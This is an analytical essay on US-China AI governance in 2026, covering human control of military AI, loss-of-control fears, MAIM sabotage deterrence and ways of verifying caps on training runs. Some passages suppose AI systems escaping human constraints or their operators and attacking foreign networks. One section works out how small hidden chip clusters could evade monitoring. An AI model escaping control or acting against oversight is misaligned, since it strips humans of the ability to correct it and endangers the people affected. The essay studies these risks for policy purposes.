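After Shenzhen, Bessent reported a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a television interview on 20 November in which he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

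One of these versions covers every military decision, while the others cover only major operations, which might leave out a drone that picks its own target or a program that automatically responds to a cyberattack. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets a day is involved in each decision but may not be in control of it. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's Russian-language service quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, but that passage does not specifically mention military operations. The US treasury secretary described the understanding on television, which gives China little to hold him to.

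Chinese officials have nevertheless made similar points for years. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In June 2026 Shen Jian, its ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control. Both governments also want AI's military benefits. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited American and Israeli strikes on Iran as an example.

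### What the experts proposed

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese security experts to discuss AI. Like the Pugwash scientists, these experts speak for themselves, not their governments, but their work helps inform official discussions. In September 2026 two participants published proposals for a case that neither government's promises cover, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a cyberattack and the country under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered it.

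Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit bans on letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and health care. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

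Sisson's rule would leave a government free to attack the same networks as long as a person gave the order. It is meant to ensure that any such attack is intentional, which would help the victim interpret the attack but would not protect the victim from it. Jiang's most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He wants one because the two countries could otherwise use the same words for very different amounts of machine independence. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

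### Misuse by third parties

A terrorist group with a powerful AI model would threaten both governments, so this should be the easiest danger for them to discuss. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) named cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the worries Xi and Trump shared before their May summit. Bessent said during the summit that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". In September Xi proposed working together against "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said both leaders had agreed to this.

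One reason for the new interest was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April 2026. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks raised high-level concern in both countries.

Yet the two governments can mean different things by "misuse." At Geneva the Americans spoke of misuse by China itself. In November Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Lonergan points out that Chinese officials also count threats to Communist Party rule among AI's security risks. An American government is unlikely to see those threats as a shared danger.

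Practical cooperation would soon reach disputed subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend limiting the talks to shared technical problems and leaving out export controls and policy on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. This would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also exclude one of the main ways to prevent misuse, because a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists must at some point decide which models anyone may download.

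### Loss of control

Chinese leaders have spoken about losing control of AI more openly than President Trump has. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum against "reckless competition among countries". Both official statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that wants international limits on AI, and its memo collects evidence for one side.

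The strongest Chinese warning came in November 2026 from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month.

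Skeptics have a good reason to discount what Chinese leaders tell foreigners. China is behind in advanced AI, so it would gain if the United States slowed down, whatever China really fears. By Kydd's reasoning, a speech in Shanghai is weak evidence, because a government that did not fear AI could give the same speech. The Qiushi essay is better evidence because the journal is written largely for party officials, whom the leadership has less reason to mislead about this. But an essay does not bind a government. Malenkov took back his 1954 warning about nuclear war within weeks, even though he was head of the Soviet government.

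"Human control" can also mean different things. Xi may mean that a person should approve each attack, that scientists should be able to shut down a dangerous system, or that the party should decide what AI is allowed to do. Each meaning would lead to different rules.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). On the day he received Xi in September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

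His government has given the danger some attention. A Fudan University preview of the May summit, citing The Wall Street Journal, listed unexpected failures or loss of control among three risks the two sides were considering for the agenda. Bessent has spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump told Fox News in May that AI was "mostly" a great thing and that "we want to have some guardrails". But Chinese officials who go by what Trump says most often would have little reason to think he shares their stated fear.

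This gap matters more than the others because winning the race to build very advanced AI could be a disaster if the winner can't control it. Two governments that believed they might lose control would be in something closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, so it would matter a great deal whether each knew that the other believed it too. A government that thinks it can control whatever it builds will still see a reason to race.

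### Talking while racing

In May, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Shortly before Xi's visit in September, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

The United States has also tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run AI models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

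Washington can impose these controls and still think AI is dangerous. An official who fears advanced AI may want to keep it from a rival for that reason, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while building more weapons. But the controls make it harder for Beijing to believe American talk of shared risk. Chinese officials say that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". If China demands looser chip rules in return for safety cooperation, the talks could stall, as nuclear talks did when Putin tied them to Ukraine. Bessent argues that the two subjects can be kept separate, and that competition has nothing to do with keeping a human involved in major military operations.

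Each side also has reason to suspect the other's motives for talking. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, supports the dialogue because it helps Washington see where China is succeeding and failing in AI. Chow quotes her asking why the United States should give up the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this might say very little in the talks. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators arguing that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that tighter controls would follow anyway.

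Wang Yi said after the September summit that the "fairness" the two leaders had agreed on meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Nixon and Brezhnev also renounced "unilateral advantage" in 1972, and later disagreed about what it meant. The American government has just tightened chip controls to preserve its lead, so it can hardly accept Wang's interpretation.

The statements come closest to mutual recognition on nuclear use, where both presidents endorsed the same principle. On misuse, each government sees a danger from third parties but also suspects the other of causing it. Mutual recognition is weakest on loss of control, because the two countries' leaders do not say the same thing about it in public.

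### Whether it would take a disaster

Some people doubt that governments will limit AI until something goes badly wrong. Weisiger's view that serious nuclear negotiation had to wait for the Cuban missile crisis supports this doubt. Most of what officials know about losing control of AI comes from forecasts and laboratory tests, which are easier to dismiss than actual deaths. A public disaster would also be hard for either government to deny, and each would know that the other had seen it.

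A disaster could just as easily make agreement harder. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union signed the test ban but also began a large missile buildup. An AI accident might persuade each government that it needs better AI to defend itself. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could also mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate strike, in which case the accident itself would start a conflict. If nobody could regain control of the AI involved in an accident, it would be too late for governments to apply what they had learned.

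The events of 2026 offer some evidence that governments can agree before a catastrophe. Mythos's capabilities alarmed officials before anyone had used the model to cause one, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue the following month. This does not show that the model caused the agreement, because Trump and Xi were also trying to calm their trade dispute and AI was one subject among many. The result was modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

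Supporters of early talks mostly ask for modest steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Tsinghua scholar in aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on safety testing, exercises that rehearse AI accidents, and a shared vocabulary. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

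The 1963 hotline is evidence for both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but both had proposed a direct line before the crisis.

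## Which AI limits could hold between states that distrust each other

Neither superpower could gain much by breaking the hotline agreement. A limit on how far the United States and China may develop AI would be much more tempting to break, and each would have to assume that the other might try. Such a limit can hold without trust only if both governments expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. That depends on how much a secret lead would be worth and how soon the rival would notice it.

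### What a lead in AI would be worth

By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and a few hundred hidden missiles would not have changed that. A lead in AI might be a far greater advantage. AI systems already help build their successors. If they did all of this work themselves, a country a few months ahead might soon be too far ahead to catch. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating would then bring a huge gain and might succeed before the rival could react, so even excellent monitoring might not save a deal.

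The political scientist James Fearon thinks people overstate this danger. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people would not provide a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command networks from others or find new ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

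If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be harmful but survivable, so a bargain would be possible. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it may attack first, even if the expectation is wrong. AI companies also have a financial interest in telling investors that their technology will change everything, and foreign governments hear those claims too.

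### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that a lead in AI could be decisive and propose using the fear of such a lead to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

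*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to invent weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not safely rely on a promise that it would not do so, but they could damage the project before it succeeded. The paper argues that this would be fairly easy because the largest data centers are so big and hot that they would be very hard to put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

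Each government would therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed to be a bid for dominance. The government would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a project that deserves sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

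Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is complete, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. To make the arrangement less dangerous, they want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. The last proposal resembles the ABM Treaty, under which each side deliberately stayed exposed to the other's missiles.

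### Objections to MAIM

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that MAD has a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for something else, whereas AI takes over research gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a state could advance in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack, and that a rival who waited until the research was fully automated might have almost no time left to act.

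Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. But both governments would know at once if a country's power grid failed, while progress inside a foreign laboratory is much harder to see, which weakens the comparison with cyberattacks.

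In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies and satellites can follow chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less money and equipment than American companies were using. Senior officials in Washington said the model had surprised them. Arnold writes that the United States might see China collecting chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. He adds that it might also miss a new kind of model until too late.

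According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers exist in any race to superintelligence, and MAIM would at least give governments a reason to let rivals see inside their AI projects. MIRI considers this circular, because a government would need that access to know when to threaten sabotage, but would rely on the threat to get it.

Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter a determined state. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering with a model can restore an earlier copy. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well continue.

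Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100, running the project costs 5, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses only that 5. Racing then makes sense if the chance of success is above 5 percent. If the rival also imposes a penalty of 20 on a failed attempt, the chance must be above about 21 percent. Deterring a state that believes the prize is huge therefore requires threatening more than its data centers, and those threats are the most likely to start a war.

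Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be worthwhile even if it only slowed a rival down. A state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal what it wanted. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

MAIM also lacks one of the main advantages of nuclear deterrence. A country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait to find out what an ambiguous warning means, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. Each side may then rush because it expects the other to. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the survivable nuclear forces of the Cold War and proposes making AI projects and the systems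 around them more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war.

This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. Resilience is safer if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, because a country that falls behind can then wait without losing its deterrent. If he is wrong, a well-protected project could give one country the decisive lead that its rivals fear.

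### Which technologies states have managed to limit

MAIM would still leave governments guessing about each other's progress, and a negotiated limit would need better information. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why states can get that information for some technologies but not others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they looked for differences in how those uses are related.

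One difference between technologies is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Heavy guns and armor mark a battleship as military, while a fermenter looks the same whether it makes vaccines or anthrax. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is high, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

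Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 weapon technologies used in modern times. Some changed category as they developed, which produced 29 cases. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft, armored vehicles |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles before 1970, plants that make nuclear fuel | Biotechnology since the 1950s, drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

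Long-range missiles became easier to limit during the 1960s. At first the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so checking a missile freeze would have meant inspecting both. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads. Satellite images were enough to tell them apart, which helps explain why SALT I needed no inspectors.

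The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle count as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

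Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control. Biotechnology is in it, and the one agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. They expect AI to be in it too. Their study offers only indirect evidence for this, because it left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is closer to those than to a missile.

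Their prediction seems right for AI in weapons. The same program might guide a delivery drone or an attack drone, and inspectors who read its code to find out could learn how to defeat other weapons that use it. Large training runs, in which developers feed data to a model until it acquires its abilities, are better candidates for limits because they need thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity.

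A cap on all large training runs would also avoid the question of whether a run is military. The 1963 test ban similarly forbade peaceful nuclear explosions along with weapon tests. But both countries would have to give up the civilian benefits of larger models. Integration would still be a problem, because a data center that trains a model may also serve banks, scientists and intelligence agencies, and an inspector could learn about all of them.

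In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognize. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require it to carry a hidden digital mark or run on separate chips. This would help countries that want others to see their strength, but a government planning a surprise would have a strong reason to leave the mark off.

### How to check a limit on training runs

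Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. To check a limit on training, each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for.

Counting new chips is the easiest part, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. A registry could record each chip's path from the factory to its owner. Chips already sold are harder to find, partly because some have been smuggled. Investigators would have to combine sales records, compulsory reports, informants and intelligence.

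Satellites can find large data centers and their power stations, and a site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips it contains. States can do this kind of monitoring now, without the other side's permission. But it reveals little about what the chips are computing, because a data center training a new model can look much like one using an old model to answer millions of customers' questions.

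Inspectors inside a data center could examine the wiring between chips, the records of their use and the programs they run. Like the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, they would have to confirm one fact without learning much else. This kind of verification is still at the proposal and trial stage. *If you can't trust then verify* explains Cankaya's draft of a system that would let adversaries check what happens inside a data center.

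Chips could eventually do some of the reporting themselves. Each chip would sign a record of its work with a secret digital key stored on it, so that inspectors could detect a forged record. Chips might also produce zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a data center's operator might prove that a run had stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its data. But the country under inspection owns the chips and could spend years learning how to tamper with them.

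These methods can measure how much computing a model used, but not how dangerous it is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used neutron readings to tell two missiles apart, and experts on both sides could agree on what the readings meant. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no measurement that would settle an argument that way.

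### A draft agreement with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what a strict limit would require. They work at MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would therefore stop progress toward it until researchers knew how to control it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check the other independently. The draft sets these limits on new training runs:

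| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed freely |

The leading companies passed 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago, so the agreement would stop them from training new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant chips will eventually do much of the monitoring, but expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

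An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden group could break the monitoring rule quickly, but not the ban. A hundred such groups together could reach 10²⁴ in about two weeks, if they lost no time exchanging data over long distances. They would cost around $50 million in total. Each group would use only about as much electricity as ten American homes, so power monitoring would be unlikely to find them, and the agreement would depend heavily on tracking chips and on informants.

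The ban would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed to get the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a run just under the limit could produce a model that would once have required about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80 times the limit. Models can also become more capable without a new training run if they run for longer on each problem.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find forbidden work. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods. This goes further than the ABM Treaty, which did not restrict laboratory research. A missile defense is useless without huge radars, but a researcher could write a better training method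 on a few pages and keep it at home.

The draft said in 2025 that its plan was technically good enough to work immediately, but that there was no political will for it. It also warned that further progress in AI would make the plan less effective, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a less ambitious agreement. To avoid surprises, the United States and China would notify each other before any training run above a certain size and let a joint office monitor it, but the agreement would not limit how large the run could be. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expected a short lead to become permanent.

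Even this agreement faces a difficult form of the transparency–security trade-off, because AI improves the tools for analyzing what inspectors collect. An analyst could combine routine reports on chip use with satellite images, electricity data, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory would finish its next model. The other side could also store the reports and study them again years later with better AI. A Chinese official today therefore can't know what a future model will infer from today's records, whereas a Soviet officer in 1988 could judge fairly well what an American inspector would learn by measuring a missile canister.

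Daley describes a possible cycle in which fear of spying leads each government to release less data, raising doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore "narrow the space for agreement" even as it detects more cheating.

The test-ban talks offer a precedent for the political part of this cycle. Scientists found that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real but hard to carry out without leaving other signs. Opponents of a complete ban emphasized how much the method might hide, while supporters emphasized how difficult it would be. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect.

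One of Daley's remedies is to design each check so that the inspected country can verify what information leaves the building. In recent research on such methods, engineers measured and reduced the leakage in six limited tasks, but this does not show that the methods would withstand a determined government. Another remedy is for experts from both countries to test the equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for about two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but AI negotiators would have far less time.

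Enforcement also depends on speed. A government can respond to a rival's new missile silo before it is finished, but if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after it ends, the violator already has the model and can copy it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a quick way to demand an explanation, and penalties both sides have agreed on beforehand.

### Companies and third countries

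During the Cold War, governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit. Private companies lead AI development, and Fujimoto and Benz note that these companies' interests may differ from their governments'. An agreement would require the companies to hand over records containing their most valuable secrets. It would also have to cover cloud providers and chip manufacturers, which each have different secrets to protect.

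Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful about companies than about treaties. They argue that companies might accept common standards to win government contracts, stay in profitable markets and get public help with the cost of compliance. That seems plausible for labeling military products, but much less so for a cap on training, which would stop the leading companies from making the products they compete to sell.

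Two countries could not enforce a cap for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, and as a last resort would let members disrupt a dangerous project. It would therefore rely on a threat of sabotage much as MAIM does, but the threat would come from a coalition enforcing published rules.

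The superpowers also worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They offered help with civilian nuclear power in return, and inspectors could check a power station without learning much about a country's army. An AI agreement could offer access to computing power for approved uses, but other countries would have to give up more, because AI is useful in almost every industry.

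### The case against binding limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control treaty. Their paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group that has long been skeptical of arms control. They consider it a category error to apply the method of counting and capping weapons to AI, and they argue that China would benefit from slowing its competitors.

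The counting objection is right about finished models. A limit on their number would be meaningless because a company can copy a model onto any number of computers, while a warhead can be in only one place. Limits on training avoid this problem by counting chips and computing, which are physical. But better algorithms make those numbers a worse guide to a model's abilities every year, and a treaty that took as long to negotiate as START I would be out of date by the time states signed it.

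The argument about China depends on who is ahead. An equal cap would restrict the leader more, because the country behind could keep developing until it reached the same level. The United States chose to keep its lead in MIRVs rather than limit them, but the lead lasted only about five years. A lead in AI could be just as temporary, but a president who thinks it might be permanent has a strong reason not to give it up. The argument also assumes that the leader can control what it builds, and if it can't, slowing down protects both countries.

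A state that opposes a treaty may still accept other limits. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out that states have often limited weapons through informal agreements or by following each other's example. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when governments can't check what an AI system can do, they could make rules about how they use it. The drawback is that if a state breaks such a rule, the victim can respond only after the damage is done.

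### Four limits compared

Of the AI limits that officials and researchers discuss most often, some would be much more tempting to break than others. The table starts with the limit that depends least on trust and on detecting violations.

| Limit | What cheating could gain | What the other side could detect | Detection and trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious AI incidents | Secrecy about an embarrassing failure | Incidents with effects abroad | Little of either |
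| Human control of nuclear use | Faster or more certain retaliation | Almost nothing | Little detection, some trust |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | An advantage in battle | Some attacks afterward, but rarely the software responsible | Close inspection or a lot of trust |
| Caps on training runs | Possibly a lasting lead | Large data centers, but not their work | Very good detection, or more trust than either side has |

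An incident notice would usually benefit the country that sends it. If a Chinese AI system escaped its operators and attacked an American network, Beijing would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered the attack. A government might lie and call a deliberate attack an accident, as Brezhnev lied over the hotline about Afghanistan, but the victim would be no worse off than without the agreement and could still look for other evidence. The two governments could finish this arrangement now by deciding which incidents require a notice and who receives it.

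Neither country could verify the other's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because the proof would be in that country's most secret software. The promise can still hold, since a government that broke it would risk being destroyed by its own mistake. The main reason to break it would be fear that a first strike would kill the country's leaders. Mueller observes that automatic retaliation would be the most credible threat of all. Forces and commanders that could survive a first strike reduce the temptation to automate, so the promise is safest when neither country thinks the other could disarm it.

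Autonomous weapons offer a more ordinary military advantage because they can choose targets and keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, while a drone that needs a human operator becomes useless. Making such a drone autonomous may require only new software. CSET's *AI Verification*, a 2021 report from a Georgetown University research center, proposes letting outside inspectors check whether a weapon contains AI and whether that AI could control restricted functions. But the weapon's owner could install different software after the inspectors left, so a broad ban would depend mostly on trust. Narrower rules, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces, have a better chance of holding because a violation would be easier to recognize and would frighten both sides.

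Caps on AI training would be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons, because data centers are harder to hide than software. But caps would still need much better detection, since missing one large training run could matter more than missing a thousand illegal drones. With the tools available in 2026, neither government could be confident of catching a determined cheater in time. Better chips and joint tests might change that. A shared belief that the winner would probably lose control of its own AI might also help a cap hold, because it would make the race more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

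Daley's agreement to declare large training runs is a more realistic first step than a cap. Because it would not limit the size of a run, a government that hid one would gain only surprise, so its rival could tolerate weaker monitoring. The two countries would also learn how well their monitoring equipment worked before they relied on it for anything more important.
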